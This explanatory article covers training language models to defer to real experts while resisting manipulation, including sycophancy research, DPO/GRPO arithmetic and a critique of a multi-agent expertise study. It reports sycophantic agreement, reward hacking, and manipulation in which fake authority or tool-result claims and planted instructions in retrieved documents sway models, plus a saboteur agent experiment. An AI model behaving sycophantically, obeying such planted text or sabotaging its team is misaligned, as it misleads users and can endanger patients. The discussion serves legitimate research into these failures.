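# Training language models to defer to real experts while resisting manipulation

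## Why deferring and resisting are hard to train together

A language model receives corrections from its users, the documents it reads, the software tools it calls and other models. Some of these sources are more accurate than the model, and its answers improve if it accepts their corrections. Others are mistaken, and a few are controlled by people who want it to give a wrong answer. Developers can train a model to accept more corrections or fewer, but as of October 2026, nobody has shown that any published method fully teaches it which ones to accept.

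Suppose a model drafts an antibiotic dose for a hospital patient and then receives this message: "I'm the ward pharmacist. This patient's kidney function has dropped since yesterday, so halve the dose." The sender may be a pharmacist who has seen the morning's blood result. But it could also be an impostor, and if the patient's kidneys are fine, half a dose will leave the infection untreated.

If a pharmacist and an impostor send identical text, the model assigns the same probability to each possible reply, because it computes those probabilities from the text in front of it. If it halves the dose 80% of the time for the pharmacist, it also halves it 80% of the time for the impostor. The first figure is the warranted acceptance rate (how often a model changes its answer when the evidence or the source justifies the change), and the second is the unwarranted acceptance rate (how often it changes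 its answer when nothing justifies the change). On this pair of cases, training can only raise or lower the two rates together. "I'm the ward pharmacist" is an authority claim, which anyone can type. To tell the two senders apart, the model would need provenance, meaning information about a message's origin that the sender cannot forge, such as a login that the hospital checked.

Most real corrections come with reasons or concern facts that the model learned from its training text, so a model could in principle sort many of the good ones from the bad. Training a model only to accept persuasion or only to resist it still goes wrong. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, only to accept good persuasion, and the rate at which it adopted misinformation in a separate test rose from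 about 61% to 86%. Training it only to resist lowered that rate to 15%, but the resisting model did poorly on a test that mixed good and bad persuasion because it over-corrected, rejecting good corrections too.

### Three ways to train a model

Post-training comes after a model has been trained to predict text, and it shapes how the model behaves towards instructions, users and other sources. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual order as supervised fine-tuning on good example replies, followed by reinforcement learning on a mixture of reward signals.

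In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects prompts with replies written by people or existing models, then adjusts the model to make each successive word of those replies more probable. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to do mathematics, describes the common training methods with one formula, in which a weight sets how strongly each example changes the model. In supervised fine-tuning, that weight is always 1. An example in which the assistant thanks a pharmacist for a correction and halves the dose therefore gets the same weight whether or not the pharmacist was right. The method also doesn't show the model any replies to avoid. If the assistant backs down gracefully in most of the examples, the model will tend to learn to apologize whenever a message looks like a correction.

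Preference optimisation works from pairs of replies to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. The older way of using such pairs is to train a separate reward model, which gives each reply a score, and then to run reinforcement learning against the scores; with human judgements this is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly. Their method, DPO, minimises this loss:

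$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred reply and $y_l$ the rejected one. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy made before this training began, usually the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. The term $h(y)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable training has made the reply $y$. The difference $h(y_w) - h(y_l)$ is large when training has made the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one. The function $\sigma$ converts $\beta$ times this difference into a number between 0 and 1, which the loss treats as the probability that $y_w$ is preferred to $y_l$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the dataset. The constant $\beta$ controls how close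 the model stays to the frozen copy. With a smaller $\beta$, the model must move further from the copy to satisfy the same preference. Training gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

Suppose that 70% of the pairs containing the pharmacist's message come from real pharmacists, with halving the dose preferred, and 30% come from impostors, with refusing preferred. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(\cdot)$ equals 0.7, which puts $\beta$ times the difference at ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With $\beta$ at 0.1, training to that minimum multiplies the odds of halving over refusing by nearly 5,000. The model would then comply almost every time, even though 30% of the messages were fraudulent, unless it started out very reluctant. Real training may stop well short of the minimum.

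Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward drops the preferences and checks the final answer. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, rewarded a model for correct final answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems, plus a small matter of format, and left the reasoning in between alone. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition went from 15.6% to 77.9%. The algorithm was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which comes from *DeepSeekMath*. For each question the model writes a group of answers, 16 in DeepSeek-AI's case, and each answer gets an "advantage" relative to the rest of its group:

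$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and $G$ the size of the group. If 4 of 16 answers are right and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the right ones get about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so, while further terms in the objective limit how far a single update can move the model and how far it drifts from a reference copy.

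The outcome version of GRPO gives every word of an answer the same advantage, so a model that adopts the right dose after checking it gets the same reward as one that adopts it because the sender claimed a title. When all the answers in a group get the same reward, the advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. *RePO* (2025) describes this limitation for questions that are much too easy or much too hard. A model that gives way to every correction will get all 16 answers wrong whenever an impostor writes in, so it will get no training signal to stop deferring in those cases.

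### How preference data can reward agreement

An outcome reward needs an answer that somebody can check. Many requests have no such answer, so developers go back to preference-based rewards for those. In its final stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-AI used them only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking, where the score goes up but the quality doesn't.

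Human preferences also introduce a bias toward sycophancy, which means giving a user's stated belief more weight than the evidence for it warrants. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), the classic work on its origin, analysed 15,000 pairs of replies on which people had already voted. GPT-4 labelled how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, and a statistical model was fitted to predict the votes from those labels. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features. However, no single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also tended to prefer more truthful replies.

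Their other experiment, which bears more directly on expertise, compared persuasive replies that agreed with the user against truthful ones on 266 common misconceptions. The preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeable reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually won, but it lost 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The agreeable replies were unusually polished, since each was the best of 4,096 attempts. Human raters, who weren't allowed to look anything up, mostly chose the truthful reply but became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. A rater who doesn't know the subject ends up grading how convincing a reply is, and impostors work on being convincing.

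Some forms of sycophancy rose during reinforcement learning against that preference model, while using it to pick the highest-scoring of several replies reduced others. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so human votes can't fully explain it.

OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It finished rolling out an update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become markedly more eager to please, even validating doubts and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). In a longer account, it explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI thought that this and other changes, each of which had looked good alone, had together weakened the main reward signal,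 which had been limiting sycophancy. The model did fine on OpenAI's standard tests, and trial users liked it. A few expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. None of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment isolating the effect of the clicks.

Newer work suggests that human raters are less to blame for sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted agreement as a fault only where the user's claim called for correction. In three preference datasets, the preferred reply was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but most commonly the two replies were equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. However,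 raters favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points when users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, made invalid moral or interpersonal claims.

A weak lean towards agreeing can still do harm, because optimisation enlarges a lean that already exists. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that light optimisation increases sycophancy if, when the user is wrong, the learned reward is higher on average for agreeing than for correcting, and reduces it if the reverse is true. In the DPO arithmetic above, a 55 to 45 split multiplies the odds of agreeing by about seven.

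Developers now often let a model do the grading, which can also train models to agree when they shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong", though nobody had asked for that. After 1,000 steps of GRPO, small models trained on 20 such values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for counterparts whose instructions favoured the opposite values. The researchers chose the 20 values because they seemed likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it. The experiment therefore shows that model-written grading instructions can increase inappropriate agreement, but it is little evidence of how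 often they do.

The same researchers also tested 14 finished models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus. Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a short user profile before the question raised the rate in every model, by 7 points on average but by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus. The profiles and questions were synthetic, so these figures don't estimate how often real users encounter the problem.

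### Who supplies the claims, and what they are entitled to

Both expertise and attacks can come from users, retrieved documents, tools, and other models. The user may be the pharmacist, the impostor, or (surely more often) someone honestly mistaken. A retrieved document may be the current drug reference or a web page where an attacker has planted a sentence. A tool such as a laboratory database may return the figure that settles the question, an outdated figure, or text inserted by an outsider. Another model may have information that this one lacks, or it may be faulty or under an attacker's control. Adversarial input is text from any of these four sources that someone intends to move the model to a wrong answer or a harmful action. Models can also fail to make full use of a good source when there is no attacker. Pappu and colleagues found in 2026 that teams of models dilute an expert's view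 even when told who the expert is.

Current models do respond to who is speaking, but they mostly rely on what the text says about the source. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) concludes that it largely is. The study took exam questions that four frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, answered correctly, and added a claim in favour of a wrong option. The models followed the claim far more often when the prompt credited it to an apparently credible outside source than when the user offered it as a personal belief. A result from a lookup tool that the model itself had called was especially influential, but most of the models moved nearly as much when the user only reported that the tool had returned that answer. An attacker with no access to a hospital's database can therefore get most of the influence of a real database result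 by claiming to have looked one up.

All of this concerns whose claims a model should believe, meaning whose claims it should let change its answer. Whose instructions it should obey is a separate question, though the two are easy to confuse because claims and instructions arrive in the same text. If the hospital that deploys the assistant tells it to answer only in French and never to discuss other patients, the model should comply, but that authority doesn't make the hospital's administrator right about antibiotics. Conversely, the model should generally accept the drug reference's claims about doses but ignore any instruction in it to email the patient's record to some address.

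A developer can train a model to follow the right instructions without teaching it which claims to believe. In the same post where OpenAI admitted it had no launch test for sycophancy, it wrote that it had extensive tests for "instruction hierarchy", the ranking of whose orders prevail when they conflict. That ranking doesn't help a model judge the claim in the pharmacist's message, which combines a claim and an instruction in one sentence. The ward may well have given the pharmacist the right to change a dose, but her claim that the patient's kidney function dropped overnight is credible because she has read the blood result, whatever her rank.

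## What happened when model teams were told who the expert was

The hospital assistant's job would be much easier if someone it trusted told it which sender was the real pharmacist. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of help in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*. In some runs, they told everyone on a team of language models which member was best informed. On ranking tasks, these teams still did much worse than the expert alone. On standard benchmarks, naming the expert helped a good deal, but the paper's headline numbers don't show this because they come from teams that weren't told.

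Each team had four members, who first answered alone. They then shared their answers in random order and talked for four rounds, and all of them could read the whole conversation. Finally, each member answered again, and the answer with the most votes became the team's answer, so an expert who persuaded nobody had one vote in four.

The researchers compared four conditions:

- **No Information:** no member has any expert material.
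- **Expert Not Mentioned:** at least one member has expert material, but the team doesn't hear who.
- **Reveal Expert:** the team also gets an announcement naming the expert.
- **Best Individual:** the expert answers alone.

They counted a team as successful only if it did at least as well as its best member, a standard that organisational psychologists call strong synergy. When a team falls short, the shortfall splits into two parts. Write $E$ for the expert's score alone, $T_0$ for the team's score without the announcement and $T_1$ for its score with it:

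$$E - T_0 \;=\; \underbrace{(T_1 - T_0)}_{\text{identification gap}} \;+\; \underbrace{(E - T_1)}_{\text{leveraging gap}}$$

The identification gap is how much the team gains from being told who the expert is, and the leveraging gap is how much it still loses afterwards. The signs flip when the score is an error, since lower is then better.

The identification gap and the leveraging gap are slightly less precise measures than their names imply. If a team ignores the announcement, the identification gap is zero, whether or not the members had already worked out who the expert was. The leveraging gap also depends on the wording of the announcement, because a more forceful one may get more deference.

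### The ranking tasks

Two of the tasks come from research on human teams. In NASA Moon Survival, a crew has crash-landed on the moon and must rank 15 items by how much they would help it survive. Lost at Sea is the same problem set after a yacht fire. The error score adds up how many places each item is from its position in an official ranking, which came from NASA for the moon task and the US Coast Guard for the sea task. A perfect answer scores 0, a random order scores about 75 on average, and a reversed list scores 112.

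Each team was all Claude 3.5 Haiku, all GPT-4o-mini, or two of each. The researchers chose these small 2024 models because they were cheap to run. One member received the official reasoning about how useful each item was, but still had to turn it into a ranking, so even the expert made errors.

On the moon task, the expert alone had an average error of 14.76. Teams had an average error of 25.35 when told who the expert was and 25.08 when not told, so the announcement made no measurable difference. Each figure is an average over 30 runs, with standard errors of about 1.6 for the teams and 0.9 for the expert, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap of more than 10 points between them. The result was similar on Lost at Sea, where the expert had an error of 20.00 and teams told who the expert was had an error of 30.59.

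The announcement naming the expert also told every team member to adopt the expert's complete ranking as a baseline, change it only for specific and well-supported reasons, and avoid compromising or averaging.

The third task, Student Body President, asks the team to rank four candidates. The facts all members share point to the wrong order, and only hidden facts, which the expert holds, point to the right one. Lower scores are better, with a random order averaging 5 and a reversed one scoring 8. Teams that didn't know who the expert was scored 6.13, which is worse than guessing, as expected when the shared facts mislead. Telling teams who the expert was lowered the score to 4.57, while the expert alone scored 2.53. On this task, failing to identify the expert accounts for about 1.6 points of the shortfall and failing to leverage the expert for about 2.0, so leveraging is no longer the overwhelming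 cause.

Pappu and colleagues also ran versions in which each member held a different part of the expert material and the announcement explained who knew what. They compared these teams with a single model that had all the material, so no team member was as well informed as the "expert" the team had to match. The moon teams again did badly, with an error of 29.43 against the single model's 15.87. On Student Body President, however, the announcement cut the relative gap from 66% to 17%, with a standard error of 18 points. The remaining gap is not reliable evidence of a shortfall, so it is hard to agree that the teams failed on every task.

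To test how much of this was due to a badly worded announcement, the researchers used GEPA, an automatic optimiser that has a model revise a prompt based on its failures. On the moon task, it produced a prompt telling members to copy the expert's ranking whenever there is any doubt and to expect very few changes. This cut the team's error from 23.2 to 16.8, closing two-thirds of the gap with the expert, who scored 13.6 in the same comparison. The researchers take this as evidence that deliberation is the bottleneck, since the prompt works by stopping the team from deliberating. That seems right, but it also means that even these small models could defer far more than they normally did. The same instruction would work just as well for a saboteur who was labelled as the expert.

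As teams grew from two to four to eight members, they fell further behind their expert on all three tasks. With the expert announced, the correlations between team size and the gap between team and expert were 0.59 for the moon task, 0.42 for Lost at Sea and 0.56 for Student Body President. Each team had only one expert, so the expert's share of the team fell from half to an eighth. The result is fairly unsurprising, because it concerns the proportion of non-experts at least as much as team size.

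The other members also tend to be wrong in the same way. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which compares debating models with published data on human groups, estimated the correlation between members at 0.56 to 0.85 for the models and 0.02 to 0.35 for people. One expert on moon survival can therefore face seven models that share the same mistaken belief.

### Is it really compromise?

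To test whether long conversations simply confuse small models, the researchers gave the expert material to all four members and had them talk under the same rules. These teams scored 16.22 on the moon task, close to the 15.03 of a single expert, and did slightly better than a single expert on the other two tasks, though with only three runs for each mix of models. So four rounds of talk do no great harm when everyone knows the same things. The control shows that the trouble starts with unequal knowledge, but it can't rule out that talk becomes harmful once members disagree, because members who have read the same notes have little to disagree about.

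To see what went wrong in the unequal teams, the researchers had another model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, label the turns in about 30 conversations per task. The labels for non-experts were deference (yielding because of the expert's status) and integrative compromise (proposing a middle position). The labels for experts were persistence and flexibility (changing their advice to suit the group). Two people checked 50 conversations and agreed with 94% of the labels.

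One exchange from the moon task shows the pattern. A non-expert wants to move the portable heating unit up the list. The expert refuses because the crew is on the sunlit side and the spacesuits control temperature. Another non-expert agrees that these are valid points, then proposes eighth place as a compromise. Nobody gives a reason for eighth place other than that it falls between the two positions.

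The table shows how each behaviour correlates with the gap between team and expert. A positive number means teams showing more of the behaviour did worse.

| Behaviour | Moon task | Lost at Sea | Student Body President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts compromise | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Non-experts defer | −0.44 | −0.06 | −0.68 |
| Expert is flexible | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Expert persists | −0.27 | 0.20 | −0.57 |

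On two tasks, the results fit the compromise explanation well, although the correlation for expert persistence on the moon task isn't statistically significant. On Lost at Sea, none of the four correlations is significant, and the one for persistence is in the opposite direction from what the explanation predicts. Those teams still scored as far below their expert as the moon teams did, so the labels didn't capture what held them back.

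Correlations like these can't establish that compromise caused the losses. In some runs, the non-experts may happen to start far from the expert. Those teams will disagree more, so they will offer more compromises, and their starting distance also makes them likely to finish further from the expert. The number of compromises would then correlate with the gap even if compromising did no harm. An experiment that forbade compromise and changed nothing else would be better evidence. The optimised moon prompt comes close because it explicitly rules out middle positions, but it also tells members to copy the expert, so its effect can't be attributed to either instruction alone.

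*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) offers a different account of why such groups converge, which is that they drift back to the underlying model's prior answer. After discussion, the majority view in groups of models generally matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly 65% to 76% of the time, even though the members had started with different evidence and positions. The two explanations predict similar results in a team of four Haikus, where three members share the same prior about heating units. They call for different training, because a model that splits differences needs to learn when a middle position makes no sense, while a model that reverts to its prior needs to learn to give outside evidence more weight.

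### What the benchmark table supports

The second half of the study used stronger models and ordinary test questions, with 100 problems from each of five tests: MMLU Pro (a broad academic exam), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), SimpleQA (short factual questions), MATH-500 (mathematics problems) and the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has very hard questions from specialists. The teams mixed models of different strengths. The HLE team, for instance, consisted of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o4-mini.

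The "expert" on each problem here was a team member that had answered it correctly before the discussion, chosen at random if there were several. If no member had been right, the label went to the model with the best overall accuracy. No member received expert notes. Teams were compared with an oracle, which counts a problem as solved if at least one member had it right. The lay summary of *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* describes this as what a team could reach by "simply trusting whichever member was right".

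The paper's conclusion states that teams underperform by 6.3% to 41.1% "even when told who the expert is". (An earlier version gave 8% to 38%.) But the formula printed with the results uses the teams that were *not* told. The last column below shows the figures recalculated for the teams that were told.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert not mentioned | Team, expert revealed | Oracle | Published gap | Gap with expert revealed |
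|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% | 14.4% | 6.5% |
| SimpleQA | 52.0% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| HLE (text only) | 29.0% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% | 41.1% | 24.2% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79.0% | 20.3% | 5.1% |

The range for teams that knew who the expert was is 3.7% to 24.2%, with every benchmark except HLE under 7%. The results also contradict the claim that leveraging is the main bottleneck. On GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA and MATH-500, teams gained 7, 9 and 12 points when told who the expert was and ended 5.8, 2.3 and 4 points short of the oracle, so the identification gap is larger on those three. Leveraging accounts for more of the loss on HLE (11.5 points against 8) and for all of it on MMLU Pro.

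For GPQA Diamond and MATH-500, GEPA found nothing better than the original announcement, a single sentence saying that a certain agent had been "deemed the relative expert on this topic". That sentence closed three-quarters of the gap on MATH-500, while several paragraphs of firm instructions had closed none of the gap on the moon task.

Teams that knew the expert also beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. The comparison favours the teams, because the researchers used the answer key to choose the expert. Whenever at least one member was right, they named a member that was right. The best single model got no such help, and nobody could provide it in a real deployment. One of the optimised prompts, written for short factual questions and so presumably for SimpleQA, even describes the expert's answer as "known to be correct".

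The results from teams that weren't told who the expert was may be more informative. On four benchmarks, the uninformed team came within two points of its best member, even though the other members were far weaker. On SimpleQA, the four models averaged 38.3% and the team scored 51%, against 52% for the best of them. A team that gave every member equal weight wouldn't normally get so close. The exception is MATH-500, where the team finished 10.5 points behind its best member. That team had the oldest and weakest models in this half of the study (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo), and two of them are the models that did so badly on the ranking tasks. Diluting an expert may be a weakness of small models that is fading in stronger ones, but the study can't confirm this because it never gave the stronger models the ranking tasks.

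The type of answer differs too. Models that disagree about whether an item ranks fourth or twelfth can settle on a position in between, which they can't do with options B and D on an exam. Integrative compromise in the literal sense can only happen on tasks like the rankings, and the researchers coded conversations only from those tasks. The evidence that models average away an expert's view therefore comes from two small models and three ranking exercises.

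The oracle is hard to use as a fair standard because it counts lucky guesses. If four models guessed at random on a four-option exam, each would score 25%, but at least one of them would be right 68% of the time. On HLE, where three of the four members scored 15% or less, some of the "experts" were probably weak models that had guessed the right answer and couldn't defend it. Rejecting a poorly defended answer is reasonable, even when the experimenter knows it is right. Still, these teams had a named expert and an instruction to defer unless they could find a specific error, and they scored about a quarter lower than the oracle. HLE remains the best evidence in this half of the study that strong models underuse an expert they know about.

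With 100 problems per benchmark, many of these differences are small enough to be noise. A score of 36% has a standard error of 4.8 points, and one of 83% has a standard error of 3.8. Comparisons between conditions are more precise than these errors suggest because the teams faced the same problems each time, but how much more precise depends on how many answers changed in each direction. The 12-point gain on MATH-500 is almost three standard errors if the announcement corrected 16 answers and spoiled 4, but less than two if it corrected 30 and spoiled 18. The published totals are consistent with both. On GPQA Diamond the two gaps are effectively tied, differing by barely one point. Across all five benchmarks the identification gap averages 7.2 points and the leveraging gap 5.9, so these results give no strong reason to think either dominates.

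Debate, and a variant in which members could abstain, also scored below the oracle on every benchmark. The researchers conclude that the failure doesn't depend on their particular discussion format. That is true in a limited sense, but few procedures without the answer key could be expected to match the oracle.

### The saboteur

For a developer, the paper's most interesting claim is that compromise protects a team from a member trying to sabotage it. To test this, Pappu and colleagues gave one member the worst possible ranking for the moon and sea tasks and instructed it to lower the team's performance. The teams' scores barely fell at any team size tested. The paper shows this only in graphs, with three runs per condition.

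The proposed explanation is that teams water down any view far from the group's, whether it belongs to an expert or a saboteur. In the terms used for the pharmacist, such a team has low warranted and unwarranted acceptance rates. That would be a trade-off, but the experiment didn't measure it. No team had both an expert and a saboteur, and the experimenters identified the expert to the team but gave the saboteur no label. The teams with a saboteur ignored an extreme view that nobody had vouched for, which is much easier than ignoring one that comes with a recommendation. A fair measurement would give the same teams the same announcement in every run and vary only whether it names the accurate member or the saboteur.

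The attack was also clumsy. Suppose three honest members have the right order and the team averages the positions each member proposes. A saboteur who reverses the whole list doesn't change the team's order, because the first item averages 4.5, the last averages 11.5, and the rest fall between them in the right order. If the saboteur instead copies the right order but moves oxygen from first place to last, oxygen ends up fourth. Real teams talk and vote, so this is only a sketch of the mechanism the researchers propose. If they are right, submitting the worst possible ranking is close to the least effective thing a saboteur could do, and the experiment provides little evidence about an attacker who wants to move one particular item.

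### Whether human teams do better

The paper repeatedly contrasts its results with those of human teams, which it describes as reliably matching their expert once they know who the expert is. The researchers didn't run any human teams and rely instead on older studies, chiefly *The effects of member expertise on group decision-making and performance* (Bonner, Baumann and Dalal, 2002) and work by Yetton and Bottger from the early 1980s.

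According to Pappu and colleagues' summary of the research, human groups can match or beat their best member when they can tell who the expert is and a right answer can be demonstrated to the others. When nobody knows who the expert is, groups usually beat only their members' average.

In other research, however, people behaved much more like the models. *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures* (Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues, 2015) found that people in Denmark, Iran and China gave a partner's opinion nearly the same weight as their own, regardless of who was better. The bias persisted when they were paid for joint accuracy, and even when they got explicit feedback about the difference in ability, which is very nearly the Reveal Expert condition.

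*What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes an experiment in which pairs of people judged faint differences in visual contrast. Pairs outperformed their better member when the two had similar ability, but not when their abilities were very unequal. A review, *Making better decisions in groups*, also concludes that people find it hard to discount less competent members, and mentions avoiding conflict as a possible reason.

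The human results may differ because only some experts can explain their judgments. Someone who knows that a compass is useless on the moon can say why, and the others can check the reasoning, while someone with slightly better eyesight can only insist on being right. If this explains the human results, the models did worse on the moon task than it first appears, because their expert had reasons and gave them. The description "unlike human teams" would also be true for only some tasks. Whatever the explanation, anyone who hopes to train models to match human teams should first specify which human results they want to match.

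### Newer models and related tests

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication. Several studies from this year bear on parts of the result.

*DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) compared three methods of deliberation between models with selecting the best response from a pool. Across 270 questions and three seeds, selection won 82.5% of the time, while the best deliberation method won 13.8% and cost more to run. This fits the view that combining answers loses the benefit of a good one, but the study didn't name an expert for the other models to follow.

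*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) seems to support the opposite view. Small groups of different models discussed estimates and reached a consensus. Combining the groups' answers gave more accurate results than pooling a much larger number of independent judgements. In all four domains tested, discussion also reduced the error relative to the average of each group's initial answers. The paper concludes that diverse models can do well together without anyone identifying the expert beforehand.

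The two findings are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Pappu and colleagues' teams also matched or beat the average of their members on every task, but they fell short of their best member. If nobody can tell in advance who the best member is, as in the estimation study, beating the average is useful and compromise is a sensible policy. Compromise becomes a fault only when there is good information about who knows more and the team doesn't use it. A developer who trains a model never to compromise would lose the benefit in cases where the best member can't be identified.

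*Worse Together* (2026) offers indirect evidence on whether stronger models still have this problem, using Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In one environment, four agents each want to get a software change merged before a deadline, but there isn't time for all of them. Teams of equals achieved 81% and 78% of the value of the best possible plan, compared with 92% and 93% when a single coordinator decided. The agents mostly failed to put the most valuable changes first. When everybody knew the release manager's priorities and a team lead began by ruling out the lowest-priority change, the teams reached 97%. This tests coordination between agents with competing interests, so it can't show whether they would defer to an expert on a question of fact. But it does suggest that current models working as equals still make poor use of information about priorities, and that they use it well once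 it comes with an explicit decision.

### Does post-training cause the compromising?

Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful and agreeable makes them more likely to look for a position that offends nobody. They call this a hypothesis. They didn't compare post-trained models with their base models, and they recommend doing so.

The related evidence is mixed. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) shows that preference optimisation can make models agree more. After one round of training that favoured the majority's answers, all three models in a debate ended up with the same answer on 43.4% of problems, up from 13.4% before training. Some of the increase may come from tidier output, since the share of responses that the researchers' software couldn't read fell from 11% to 0.6%. More importantly, the training deliberately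 rewarded consensus, so the result shows that post-training can produce consensus-seeking, but not whether ordinary post-training does. Agreement also isn't the same as compromise, because a team that adopts its expert's answer agrees completely.

*12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) reports nearly the opposite of the hypothesis. When models played the jurors from the film *12 Angry Men*, they reproduced the arguments and the dissent but rarely changed their minds. The paper attributes this rigidity to heavy RLHF, the training on human judgements that Pappu and colleagues would blame for too much accommodation. The attribution is weak because the study is, by its own description, exploratory and uses a single fictional case. Still, both effects could be real. A model might keep its own view while using conciliatory language. In a ranking task, it would then produce proposals that grant the expert's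 points but still move the heating unit to eighth place.

Comparing teams of base models with teams of post-trained models would be hard to interpret. A base model has only learned to continue text, so it may not take turns in a discussion or follow the instruction to give a final ranking, and a difference in team scores could reflect that rather than a change in deference. It would be more informative to save copies of one model after supervised fine-tuning, after preference optimisation and after reinforcement learning, then run the same expert and non-expert teams with each copy. If compromise increases sharply after preference optimisation, the preference data should be changed. If it is already present after supervised fine-tuning, cleaning up the preference data won't remove it.

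## Stating when a model should defer

To train the hospital assistant, a developer needs examples labelled "accept this correction" or "keep your answer", and someone has to decide which corrections get which label. Philosophers have long debated the similar question of what you should do when someone who knows more disagrees with you. Some think the expert's judgement should replace your own, while others think you should weigh it as strong evidence alongside everything else you know. Both sides mostly assume you have already found a real expert, so neither offers a complete rule for a model that strangers can lie to, but their arguments help in building one.

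### Replacing your judgement or weighing it

The first view comes from political philosophy. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. One of his earlier arguments is about track records, and Lackey (2018) quotes it in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* before attacking it. Suppose someone is wrong more often than an authority, and she makes up her own mind before giving the authority's answer some extra weight. She does as well as the authority in cases where the extra weight changes her mind, and as badly as before in the rest. Raz concludes that she would do best to let the authority's judgement replace hers entirely.

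Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time and an expert does so 95% of the time, with independent mistakes. They disagree on 41% of the questions, and the expert is right in about 93% of those disagreements. A model that defers in a random half of the disagreements is right 77.5% of the time, while one that always defers is right 95% of the time.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski applied the idea to belief. According to Baril's review of her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, her preemption thesis holds that an authority's belief gives me a reason that replaces my other reasons and "is not simply added to them". I should treat someone as an authority if I conscientiously judge that I'd do better by believing them than by working the matter out myself. I still have my old reasons, but I may no longer use them on this question.

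The best objection to letting an authority's word replace all one's other reasons is that authorities sometimes talk nonsense. If a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life, and his word has replaced all her other reasons, she has no way to recognise the advice as absurd. Zagzebski answers that the patient trusts her belief about the pills more than she trusts the doctor, so she can stop treating him as an authority. Lackey points out that comparing the two is just weighing evidence, which seems right.

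Grundmann gives a better reply in *Preemptive Authority*. He thinks an expert's judgement replaces a layperson's reasons only when those reasons fall within the expert's domain and the expert has presumably considered them. The patient shouldn't argue pharmacology with her doctor, but she can notice that she has never heard of anyone taking so many pills, which is evidence about what other doctors think. Grundmann accepts that, on this view, a patient cut off from all outside medical opinion might have no grounds to refuse. He also warns against rejecting advice merely because it seems absurd. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game-show contestant can double her chance of winning by switching doors, yet about 85% of people refuse to switch. A model that rejects whatever seems absurd will reject some of the most useful corrections it gets.

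Lackey defends the rival view that an expert is always an adviser. She compares the listener to a juror, who hears expert witnesses from both sides and has to evaluate all the evidence.

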